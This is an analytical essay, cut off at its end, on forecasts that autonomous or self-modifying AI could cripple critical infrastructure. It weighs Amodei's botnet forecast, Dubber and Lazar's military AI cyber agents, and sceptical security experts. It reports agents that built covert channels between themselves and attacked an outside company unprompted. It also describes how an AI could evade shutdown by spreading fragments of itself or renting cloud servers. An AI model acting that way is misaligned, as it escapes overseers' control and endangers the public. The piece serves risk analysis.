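# Self-modifying AI attacks on critical infrastructure: the forecasts of civilisation-scale harm and how plausible they are

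## What the scenario is, and the terms it depends on

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, fuel, communications, transport, finance and hospitals. Computers run nearly all of it, and criminals and governments have been breaking into them for decades, mostly to steal and occasionally to sabotage. Societies have so far absorbed the damage, but some researchers and AI executives, including Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, think AI could change that.

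In the most extreme version of the forecast, a general-purpose AI system breaks into the networks of many infrastructure operators at about the same time, without a person directing each step. It copies itself onto other computers, so switching off one machine does not stop it, and it changes its methods as defenders respond. It then disables the equipment that supplies power, water, fuel and communications across one or more whole countries. There are too few spare parts, repair crews and working telephones to restore these services before, without them, people start to die and the institutions that would have organised the recovery start to break down.

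The scenario combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. An AI might get into a utility's network but be unable to damage any of its pumps. Or it might black out a region, but only for a few days.

### How infrastructure is run

A water company or electricity utility has two kinds of computer network. The office network handles email, payroll, billing and customer records, much like any other firm's. The other network connects the computers that run physical equipment, which are called operational technology. These include controllers, small industrial computers wired to a pump, a valve or a circuit breaker. A controller repeatedly reads a sensor, such as one measuring the level in a tank or the current on a line, and opens or closes something in response. Control-room software collects the readings from many controllers, displays them to staff and sends the staff's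 commands back to the controllers.

Operators usually put barriers between the office network and the operational technology, which controls physical equipment. The barriers are seldom complete, because billing needs meter readings and manufacturers want to service their machines remotely. An intruder in the office network can steal or scramble data, which may ruin the firm. To move a breaker, the intruder must also get into the operational technology and know what that plant's controllers do, which varies between plants.

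Software has caused physical damage before. Stuxnet, a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself) that came to light in 2010, reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses it as the historical precedent for AI-driven cyberattack. Stuxnet was also very narrowly targeted. Its destructive part activated only when it detected the Siemens control systems in use at Natanz, as Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*.

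The other systems depend on electricity. Water companies pump with electric motors, filling stations need power to lift fuel out of their tanks, and phone masts have backup batteries that run down in an outage. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* that many other sectors would struggle to function without power. The grid also depends on other systems. Its operators need communications to coordinate repairs, their crews need diesel, and gas-fired power stations need a working gas network.

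The insurance market Lloyd's described such a case in a 2015 scenario, which the blog Avian Flu Diary (2026) relays. Hackers shut down parts of the US grid, leaving 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC without power. Lloyd's expected this attack on one sector to raise deaths as health and safety systems failed, disrupt water supplies as pumps failed, close ports and throw transport into chaos.

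Damage can also spread within the grid through cascading failure, in which the loss of one component overloads others, which then fail too. The size of a blackout therefore need not be proportional to the number of places attacked. But restoring power also restores many of the services that depend on it, so the length of an outage matters at least as much as how many services fail on the first day.

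### What "self-modifying" can mean

People use the phrase "self-modifying AI" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The oldest, dating from about 1990, is malware (hostile software) that rewrites its own code. Each copy re-encodes itself so that antivirus tools looking for a known pattern miss it, but its behavior stays the same. AI makes the rewriting more flexible. In 2025 the security firm ESET identified what it claimed was the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, which could generate malicious code and extortion messages, according to Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*.

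An ordinary worm exploits a single flaw, so patching that flaw stops it. A worm that University of Toronto researchers built in 2026 looked for different flaws on different machines as it spread, and within a week it had exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated corporate network with no human involvement, according to Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026). The network was a cyber range, on which researchers can test attacks safely.

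Self-modification can also mean that an AI agent rewrites its own tools and instructions. An agent consists of a model, which does the reasoning, and a surrounding program that gives the model goals, a memory and tools to act with. The agent can keep notes on what worked, write itself a better tool, or start extra copies of itself with narrower instructions. These changes can make it much more effective, but they don't change the underlying model or the limit on what it can work out.

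Self-modifying AI can also mean AI that improves the models that succeed it, usually called recursive self-improvement. An AI system does the research and engineering to build a more capable model, that model builds the next, and so on. Chin describes sudden loss of control as a case in which an AI rapidly reaches superintelligence by this route or through some other "fast takeoff". Training a leading model takes a large data centre and a great deal of money, so this process seems much more plausible inside an AI company than on hijacked office computers.

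Forecasts often shift between these meanings. David Lie of the University of Toronto said in Scientific American that the AI-powered worm "can learn". That is a fair description if learning means adjusting its attack to what it finds. A reader thinking of recursive self-improvement will take it as a much stronger claim, that the worm grows more intelligent after its release.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names self-replication, self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as possible sources of loss-of-control risk, in the same sentence as deception and power-seeking. A regulator has good reason to define the risk broadly, but the list does little to distinguish these abilities, and a program that has one may lack another. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote the code's definition in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization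 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, then apply a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering to AI. They note that their work does not yet fully address systems that recursively self-improve or modify their own training process.

Self-replication does not require self-modification, since every worm replicates and most never change. For an AI system, replication means setting up working copies of itself on other computers, which need enough memory and processing power to run the model. This is easier with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot switch the copies off. A successful worm often creates a botnet, a set of hijacked computers under one controller. Whether a botnet could also run the AI that controls it depends on the kind of machines in it.

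### Who the attacker is

Most of the present concern is about misuse, in which people such as extortionists, activists, terrorists or spies deliberately use AI to do harm. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, distinguishes AI that assists with steps of an attack from AI that carries out the whole attack, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The report's finding that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks unaided became outdated within the year, but the distinction still holds. An attack counts as autonomous when the AI chooses and carries out the steps without a person directing each one, though it is still misuse if a person ordered it.

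A state might go further and build an autonomous weapon, a system that its military or intelligence service releases to run a campaign by itself. States have the money, the skills and sometimes the wish to attack infrastructure, but they risk retaliation from the victim. Such weapons also sometimes spread beyond their intended targets.

An AI could also attack without anyone ordering it to, a possibility that was hypothetical until recently. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before the attack, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to share messages without humans noticing, and used it to help each other with the tasks OpenAI had set them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*. A model-hosting company is very different from a power grid, but the case shows that an unordered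 attack on an outside organisation is possible.

Under the stricter definition, from the International AI Safety Report, loss of control occurs when AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", as quoted by Barrett and colleagues. An attack that nobody ordered is therefore a serious accident but not a loss of control if the developer can still shut its agents down. Control can also be lost after a state orders an attack, if the weapon stops responding to its operators.

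Barrett and colleagues also describe a route with no break-in, in which people put an AI in charge of a power grid or a financial system and later find they cannot direct it. This is part of the wider worry about AI and infrastructure, but it is a different scenario from one in which an AI breaks in.

An attacker's motive limits how much damage it will try to do. A ransomware gang needs working banks to collect its ransoms, and a government at peace gains little from its neighbour's collapse. Very few human groups want a society to fail, so the most extreme outcomes seem to require one of those groups, a major war, or an AI whose aims do not depend on human society continuing.

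### How large the harm would be

The usual reference point for a very bad cyberattack is NotPetya, a worm that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. In June 2017 it spread through Ukraine and then well beyond, although its makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. According to one Ukrainian official, it wiped a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery. Halstead and Righetti report that it hit 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank, 70% of those at the post office, and virtually every Windows machine in a group of hospitals. The Danish shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, but one backup machine in Ghana survived because a local power cut had taken it offline.

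The damage is commonly put at $10 billion, but that figure is less certain than it looks. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study with a published method. It counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms outside Ukraine and estimated a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue among companies that depended on them, for a total of $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars. This total overstates the loss to society because some of that revenue presumably went to competitors, but it also leaves out losses in Ukraine, which had three-quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti also made an estimate from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost his country 0.5% of its output, which gave about $2.6 billion worldwide. They settle on a range of $3 billion to $10 billion and put more weight on the upper end.

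NotPetya is the costliest cyberattack in history only if we set aside much larger estimates for older worms, such as $67 billion for MyDoom. Setting them aside seems right, since nobody has published the calculations behind them, and estimates for SoBig, another worm of the period, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion at a single congressional hearing. Halstead told Transformer that even very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

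No cyberattack is known to have caused $100 billion in damage, but some detailed scenarios reach that size. Lloyd's imagined a worm that encrypts the data of between 250,000 and 613,000 companies and put the global cost at $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti give about $150 billion as a rough upper bound on the damage a worm could cause today. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack on the US grid would cause $100 billion in damage if it blacked out around 100 million people for about a week.

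Models of cyberattack damage become unreliable at around a trillion dollars. WannaCry, another 2017 worm, infected some 230,000 computers in about seven hours before a researcher triggered a kill switch in its code. Halstead and Righetti calculate that if it had kept doubling at the same rate for another twelve hours, and damage had risen in proportion, the total would have reached $2.2 trillion, but they think this figure is too high. Spread slows as a worm runs out of uninfected machines and defenders take systems offline, and a company with a tenth of its computers down has often stopped work already, so losing the rest adds little damage. Headlines about trillion-dollar market losses are also a poor guide to damage. Chin recounts that in the Flash Crash of 2010, nearly $1 trillion in US share value vanished and prices rebounded, all within half an hour.

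Civilisation-scale harm is damage that leaves a large society unable to feed, govern or rebuild itself for years. It is less severe than what the literature calls existential risk, which includes a collapse with no recovery. An example of civilisation-scale harm would be a continent losing power for many months, with water, fuel and food distribution failing in turn. No cyberattack has come close to this. For comparison, if the United States lost half its output for five years, the loss would be about $80 trillion.

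World output in 2026 should be about $123.6 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which draws on International Monetary Fund data. The table converts each level of damage into the time the world economy would take to produce output of the same value.

| Damage | Example | Equivalent in world output |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | NotPetya, 2017 | 43 minutes |
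| $100 billion | A week's blackout for 100 million people (GovAI) | 7 hours |
| $1 trillion | No accepted case; simple extrapolation from WannaCry passes it | 3 days |
| About $80 trillion | Half of US output lost for five years | Nearly 8 months |

If AI made the worst attack on record ten times worse, the attack would be roughly as bad as the Lloyd's worm. It would have to be another 800 times worse to match the bottom row.

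Money is a crude measure at this end of the scale, however. It leaves out deaths, and prices mean little once markets have stopped working. It also doesn't show how concentrated the damage is. The world produces $100 billion in seven hours, but that is close to what Ukraine produced in all of 2017, going by the minister's percentage. A loss that would mean a bad quarter for insurers if it were spread over the globe could be a national catastrophe if it fell on one country of Ukraine's size.

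## The case that an AI could carry out such an attack

The best-known forecast of this kind is in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which called on AI companies to slow down. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to hijack computers across "the entire internet" and keep control of them as a botnet, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. That window runs from March to September 2027.

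"Hundreds of billions" presumably means at least $200 billion. That is slightly more than Lloyd's worst case for its imagined worm, and more than Halstead and Righetti's rough ceiling of $150 billion for the damage a worm could do today. But even $900 billion would be well short of civilisation-scale harm, at about a ninetieth of what the United States would lose if its output halved for five years. Amodei's deadline applies only to damage in the hundreds of billions. He writes that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails, but he does not say when or by how much.

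### How Amodei reaches his forecast

Amodei starts from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thinks the incident is too easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the losses were small. He distinguishes the agents' abilities from their disposition, which he argues was already dangerous. In his view, a more capable swarm with the same misalignment (goals or behaviour that differ from what the developers intended) could have caused a catastrophe.

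The forecast also holds only if AI systems become more capable quickly and their behaviour does not improve as fast. Amodei says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

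Self-modification also enters his argument here, as recursive self-improvement inside AI companies before any escape. The swarm doesn't have to make itself more intelligent once it is loose, because its developers will already have used AI to do that.

On behaviour, Amodei points out that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. There were more of them than the public knew in July. Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (2026) reports that researchers have found at least ten further websites that OpenAI's agents used for unauthorised communication. They have also linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a library of shared software. Amodei doesn't think developers know how to fix this yet. He writes later in the essay, "We still only understand a tiny fraction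 of what goes on inside these models" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

The argument is reasonable in outline, but some of its steps are much better supported than others. There are now documented cases of agents attacking outsiders without being asked to. It is less clear how far this applies to AI in ordinary use, because according to Franzen, OpenAI was running the July agents with reduced safeguards to see the most they could do. It is also a very big step from breaking into one company to controlling a large share of the world's computers. Amodei offers no calculation for the 6 to 12 months or the hundreds of billions. Both are the judgement of someone who sees unreleased models and his own company's measurements of them. That access is a reason to take the figures seriously, but it also means that outsiders cannot check his reasoning.

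His argument doesn't require "the entire internet", because a botnet that held a modest fraction of the world's machines could do enormous damage. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said of a larger version of the July attack that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster".

The forecast is also hard to test, because Amodei says that a swarm could be capable of this, not that one will do it. In November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on choices, and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If September 2027 passes without an attack, he could reasonably say that the industry had slowed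 down or improved its safeguards. The clearest check would be to have outside evaluators test whether the models of that date could do what he feared.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted within hours that he agreed with Amodei about the need to "pace the frontier". This supported Amodei's proposed remedy, but the post, as Franzen quotes it, doesn't mention a botnet.

### The older argument, and a complaint about it

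In a 1951 speech, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and might one day take control, according to CBS News. The modern version of this fear took shape in the 2010s, when two writers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, argued that the danger lay in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) summarises both arguments. Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that intelligence does not imply benevolence, so a superintelligence would pursue its own goals relentlessly and with indifference to human survival unless its makers had specified those goals very precisely. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such a system could outsmart any attempt to contain it, so people had to work out how to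 control one before building it.

Amodei had partly distanced himself from this tradition. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned against "doomerism", his term for thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and criticised people who had called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. He also objected that the older argument tacitly assumed an AI would fix on one narrow goal. A participant in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that this was a carefully argued conclusion, not a hidden assumption. Amodei's September forecast doesn't depend on this dispute, because it is based on what agents did in July rather than on a theory of what superintelligences must want.

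Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, instead criticise the older accounts for showing that a catastrophe is conceivable without explaining how a misaligned AI would turn its aims into large-scale damage. They make the same criticism of more recent work. A 2023 catalogue of AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describes many ways for people to misuse AI, but for a real loss of control it offers only a general conjecture about deception. A 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also leaves the mechanism unspecified. Dubber and Lazar think this vagueness could delay government action, because a government that hears only about a distant superintelligence may decide that it can wait for clearer signs.

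Some of the loudest warnings still lack specific scenarios. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and has warned that AI could end humanity, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

### Weapons that states would build

Dubber and Lazar expect governments to build "military AI cyber agents", their term for AI systems that plan and carry out cyber operations with no human involvement. The danger in their own scenario is that a government loses control of one of these agents, which need not be superintelligent.

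Dubber and Lazar argue first that the parts mostly exist. Security specialists often divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the final aim. In mid-2025, Dubber and Lazar judged that specialised AI tools could already carry out the first six independently or nearly so. They called the last stage, in which an attacker inside the network must decide what to do there, the weakest link. They described the module that would direct the whole operation as technically possible but not yet a reality. They expected it to follow if AI continued to manage increasingly long tasks, and AI has since done so.

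Their second argument is about motive. Their scenario involves a state that wants to threaten a power grid, which is much easier to explain than an AI that comes to want to destroy one, as in Bostrom's. Governments already use cyber weapons against infrastructure because threatening mass disruption gives them leverage, so Dubber and Lazar expect an AI weapon to target electricity, fuel and water from the outset. They also think that some states would want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. It would appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford a nuclear arsenal. And if each state fears that its rivals will field these weapons first, all of them have a reason to deploy their own before testing them properly.

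In January 2025 the security company Goldilock predicted an AI-powered successor to Stuxnet that would find new targets by itself, and expected foreign governments to deploy such malware first, according to Axios' *AI will supercharge cyber weapons within two years, experts warn* (2025). The two-year forecast runs to January 2027. BlueDot's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* says an attacker would prefer a cyberattack to a bomb because it is deniable and cheap, and because the attacker can adjust the harm from temporary disruption to permanent damage.

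The last of these reasons counts against Dubber and Lazar, however. The owner of a weapon that copies itself and picks its own targets cannot adjust how much harm it does, as the makers of NotPetya found when it spread beyond Ukraine. A government that values precision would want to keep an AI weapon under close control. Dubber and Lazar would have to reply that fear of rivals outweighs this caution, or that a dead hand is supposed to work without its owner. Both replies seem possible, but they fit a desperate or frightened state better than a typical one.

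Dubber and Lazar rely most on the third argument, which is about survival. They compare a robot's escape from its operators to an industrial accident, because the robot eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software has no such limit. A weapon that had spread copies of itself across the world's networks, or had split its model into pieces held on many machines with spares of each piece, could lose some of those machines and rebuild itself elsewhere. Defenders would have to find every fragment and could never be certain that they had. Dubber and Lazar say that eliminating it might require re-engineering large parts of the world's telecommunications. They imagine it as quiet and only intermittently active, and say it could get loose through a deployment that goes wrong or an escape during development.

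They concede that a model split across distant machines would run slowly, because its parts must constantly exchange data over connections that may be poor. They consider this an engineering problem and expect a well-resourced state to solve it within a few years.

They also answer three objections:

- Autonomous systems are brittle and fail when they meet something unexpected. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are much easier for software to interpret than a battlefield is, because traffic follows published rules and comes with labels. WannaCry and NotPetya were each a few hundred kilobytes in size and could not adapt at all, yet by Dubber and Lazar's figure they did more than $14 billion of damage.
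- A large model would give itself away by the traffic it creates when it copies itself. They reply that intruders have repeatedly moved hundreds of gigabytes without anyone noticing in time, and cite four cases, including the breach of the health insurer Anthem and a 2024 leak from the telecoms company AT&T.
- Governments could ban such weapons. They reply that cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, that inspectors cannot easily verify a ban, and that code leaks in a way that uranium doesn't. Someone has already stolen and published hacking tools belonging to America's National Security Agency.

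The first and third replies are fairly strong. The second proves less than it appears to, because a model would also have to stay unnoticed after it was moved. A thief needs to go undetected only while the data is leaving, but a model has to keep using someone else's processors and electricity for as long as it runs, so the owner has many more chances to notice.

The scenario also lacks a detailed account of how an agent would cause physical damage. The one hypothetical operation that Dubber and Lazar describe in full targets an electoral commission. The agent erases the voter rolls and their backups eight days before a vote. That would be a serious attack on a democracy, but it requires only an office network. They give no comparable account of an agent stopping a pump or opening a breaker, although their title refers to infrastructure. Their definition of catastrophe also includes events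 well short of civilisation-scale harm. They take it from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who placed the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the bottom of his scale. The tsunami killed more than 200,000 people, but the countries it struck continued to govern and feed themselves.

### An AI with its own computing power

In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described a simpler way for an AI to survive. An AI willing to bend the rules to reach its goal could rent computers from a cloud company and move onto them, paying the bills itself or leaving them to someone who did not know it was there. Its developer could then no longer switch it off. It could spread further by hacking more machines or obtaining money, for instance in Bitcoin.

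Running on cloud servers solves a problem that a botnet of office computers does not, because cloud companies own the kind of machine a large model needs. But it also makes the AI dependent on a business that keeps records of its customers and can disconnect them, so Aguirre's claim that "there's no one to turn you off" holds only while the cloud company is unaware of what is happening. Aguirre is more cautious about motive, and grants that an AI might have no clear reason to hack a hospital. Criminals seeking a ransom and hostile governments do have a reason, and he finds it easy to imagine them using such systems against infrastructure.

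### Warnings about people using AI

Most of the other dated forecasts also describe attacks directed by people. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who heads the AI research company Elicit, said in October 2026 that AI-powered attacks could plausibly strike the power grid, financial systems, internet infrastructure or water supplies within a year. He advised people to prepare for two weeks of disruption by storing 14 gallons of water per person, keeping enough cash for several weeks and, if they could afford it, buying $5,000 worth of backup power. According to the Tom's Guide article *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*, he gave no evidence for the timing.

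His warning followed an attack on hundreds of French supermarkets, in which hackers reached refrigeration controllers through the internet and raised the temperature of some units to 50°C. Food spoiled and some shops reported fires. Nobody has confirmed that the hackers used AI. The attack shows that intruders can cause physical damage at many sites in one night when the sites use the same type of poorly protected equipment, though a supermarket freezer is a far easier target than a substation. Stuhlmüller's advice to buy two weeks of food suggests that he expects shops to reopen after an attack.

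CSIS sets its scenario in 2030. Power fails across the United States, and people can't withdraw money or buy food or petrol. Aircraft are grounded, phone lines are dead, and hospitals are using up their backup power. The government suspects an attack but doesn't know who is behind it or why, and cannot tell whether several adversaries are working together or one has a new weapon. As evidence that this is plausible, CSIS cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks in hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute. AI is a tool in this scenario, and the worry is that it gives terrorist groups and even individuals an ability that only states used to have.

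Andrew Faulhaber doesn't explain how the attacker in his scenario gets from the networks to the equipment. He gives more detail about the obstacles to recovery. The federal agency that coordinates the response to a cyberattack has no clear authority to direct other parts of the government, private companies own most of the infrastructure and mostly don't have to cooperate, and an attack on several sectors would probably disrupt the communications that all of them need. But he is writing about how the country could survive, and he thinks it can if it prepares.

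Forecasts from a broader range of experts are less dramatic. In October 2026 AI experts told Axios that a major incident, perhaps one affecting finance, electricity and water, could come within 6 to 12 months, according to AzerNEWS's *AI experts warn of potential major cyberattack in coming months*. A month later Axios spoke to more than 50 people in government, business, AI and cybersecurity, who mainly expected disruption in 2027 to be so frequent that it would come to feel like bad weather, Inc. Russia reports. They thought an attacker would probably need to be a state to black out an entire region. In a forecast that runs to 2028, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects criminals and states to use AI to exploit long-standing weaknesses in important systems on a large scale, according to the Romanian report *Inteligența artificială ar putea fi folosită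 pentru atacuri asupra infrastructurii esențiale*.

### The argument as five premises

These authors disagree about who attacks and when, but their scenarios draw on the same few claims. The full scenario, in which an AI acting alone brings down a society, needs all five:

1. Capability: AI agents can break into a large number of networks, including well-defended ones, and carry the attack through without people directing them.
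2. A reason to attack: somebody orders the attack, or the agents' own goals lead to it.
3. Survival: the agents keep running while their developer, cloud companies and governments try to shut them down.
4. Physical reach: access to networks becomes control of equipment, so that power, water and fuel actually stop.
5. Spread beyond repair: the damage is so wide and so lasting that the means of recovery fail as well.

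The table shows which premises each author gives reasons for and which he takes for granted.

| | By when | Capability | Reason to attack | Survival | Physical reach | Spread beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | March to September 2027 | Argues | Argues, from the 2026 incidents | Assumes | Not in the dated forecast | Suggests, without a date |
| Dubber and Lazar | No date | Argues | Argues, from states' interests | Argues | Assumes | Assumes |
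| Aguirre | No date | Assumes | Argues for human attackers only | Argues | Assumes | Does not address |
| Stuhlmüller | October 2027 | Assumes | Assumes | Not needed | Assumes | Does not claim |
| CSIS | 2030 | Argues | Leaves open | Not needed | Assumes | Argues in part |

These authors give the most reasoning for the first three columns, which concern software, where most of them have their expertise. None of them gives an argument for physical reach. Amodei's botnet wouldn't need it, since it could do all its damage by wiping and locking computers. The others assume that an AI inside the network could cut the power.

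Dubber and Lazar offer little more support for premise 5. They say that infrastructure often lacks manual controls and other fallbacks, and blame cost and misplaced confidence in existing defences. But they also recommend these fallbacks, along with paper records and segmented networks, which suggests that they think the damage can be limited.

One can build a stronger case than any of them makes by starting with Dubber and Lazar's state. A military that wanted to threaten an enemy's grid would supply its weapon with what its spies had learned about particular plants, perhaps over years, and rehearse the attack on copies of the equipment, so the AI would not have to work out an unfamiliar substation by itself. People would provide the motive and much of the physical reach. The AI would contribute speed, the ability to attack hundreds of sites at once, and persistence after its makers had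 lost control. This version requires a government willing to build a weapon it might be unable to recall, but not an AI that hates anyone or becomes superintelligent after its release. It does not make premise 5 more plausible, because even a state that can turn off another country's power has to keep it off for months against engineers who are trying to restore it.

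## The case that the forecast is far-fetched

Many cybersecurity specialists reject the forecast, but they object to different parts of it. Some think an AI could not do damage anywhere near the scale of a whole civilisation. Others expect serious, even deadly, attacks on infrastructure, but think people will be responsible for them.

### What it would mean to take over the internet

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported security professionals' reactions three days after Amodei published his essay. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible even for AI agents, and very expensive. The internet is many separate networks running on different technologies, so a method that works on one may fail on the next. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over"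 means in practice.

If it means controlling every network, her objection seems decisive. But Amodei's damage estimate doesn't depend on total control, and variety is a smaller obstacle to a partial takeover because some software is nearly everywhere. In August 2026 American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language used by 70% of websites, that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, according to the Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has sent UK organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about vulnerabilities in PHP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

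Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. Customers let a supplier's updates and remote connections through their defences, so an intruder who controls the supplier gets the same access. Criminals have already tried this with AI tools. In one attack, hackers broke into a cloud backup company and used its connections to try to enter more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 environments, according to a Washington Post article that the Greek news site Enikos summarised after an FBI warning in November 2026. It is not clear how many attempts succeeded.

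Madduluri thinks persistent swarms could cause "many billions in damage today". That is plausible, but smaller than Amodei's claim, and disrupting many organisations is different from keeping them offline. In November 2026 outages blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries, grounded all US air traffic and disrupted a classified network at the National Security Agency. Wilson reports that US officials blamed a rush to install software fixes. Few attackers have ever disrupted so many important organisations in a week, yet society kept working. An attacker would be worse than an accident, because it could break systems again while engineers were repairing them. Still, the outages suggest that a failure can be very widespread without coming close to the collapse of society.

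### The missing steps

Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He told Sabin that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how to get from the concept to reality. This criticism is fair to Amodei's essay but less fair to Dubber and Lazar, who set out many of their steps. A missing argument is a reason to give the forecast less weight, but not a reason to think it false.

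Another reason to doubt the forecast is that a long attack has many stages, and an agent that makes mistakes will probably fail at one of them. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, replied that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". He argued that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption.

The arithmetic partly supports him. If an attack takes ten steps and an agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the attack about 11% of the time. One agent attacking one company would probably fail, but if a thousand agents each attacked a different company of a similar kind, roughly 107 of them would succeed.

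Having many agents helps much less against a particular target, such as the control room of a national grid, because a barrier that stops one agent will tend to stop the others, and each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice. An article in Lawfare argues that attackers have less to gain from automation than defenders do, because attack depends on deception and defence on detection. It adds that no state has yet used AI for a cyberattack that would previously have been impossible. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* concludes that automation probably won't make a "cyber Pearl Harbor" more likely, since state hackers who work faster run a greater risk of getting caught or of something going wrong.

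This argument assumes that the attacker wants to avoid getting caught. A spy does, because discovery ends the operation. A state at war, or an AI that punishment wouldn't deter, might need stealth only until it was in position to do damage. But getting into position could still take months, and Nelson's merely good-enough agents seem poorly suited to that. They are better suited to a broad, messy attack on badly defended organisations, with damage closer to NotPetya's than to the collapse of a society.

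### Whether defenders can keep up

John Halstead told Transformer in 2025 that a catastrophic attack sets "a very high capability bar". The attacker has to perform many different kinds of task and act independently in unfamiliar systems. He thought an AI able to break into the most secure systems would be "very close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.

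This argument is mainly about timing, and it is now dated. AI's hacking abilities have improved a lot since 2025, and in December 2026 the NCSC published a statement titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The hardest targets may still be out of reach, but the failures of 2025 models are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2027.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told Transformer in 2025, "I'm not worried," although he expected AI to get better at attacking and called the transition "kind of scary". Early attempts to have AI break into a network by itself had produced poor results. In the long run he expected defenders to benefit more, because both sides can use AI to find flaws but defenders can then fix the ones they find. He imagined that within about ten years programming tools would catch flaws before release.

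Schneier's argument is weakest where it relies on flaws being fixed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge" organisations, which depend on old software, staff their security roles poorly and struggle to follow good practice. For them, a published fix may only help attackers find the flaw. Governments have the same problem. A British government plan of January 2026 put legacy systems at around 28% of the government's technology, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The November outages suggest that fixing flaws quickly is also risky, since some of the world's best-resourced organisations disrupted their own services by hurrying.

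Schneier sounded much more worried by July 2026. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), on his blog, he argued that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training that gives people dangerous skills also gives them a moral code, and that AI offers the skills without the training. He doesn't expect AI companies' safeguards to solve this in the long term, because people can run smaller models on their own computers. He says these models, especially in groups, are already as good as the leading ones. That seems too strong as a general claim, but his argument only requires them to be good enough to help someone do harm.

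He could hold both views consistently. Software may eventually become much safer, but the years before that may be more dangerous because more people can exploit the flaws that remain.

### The danger from people using AI

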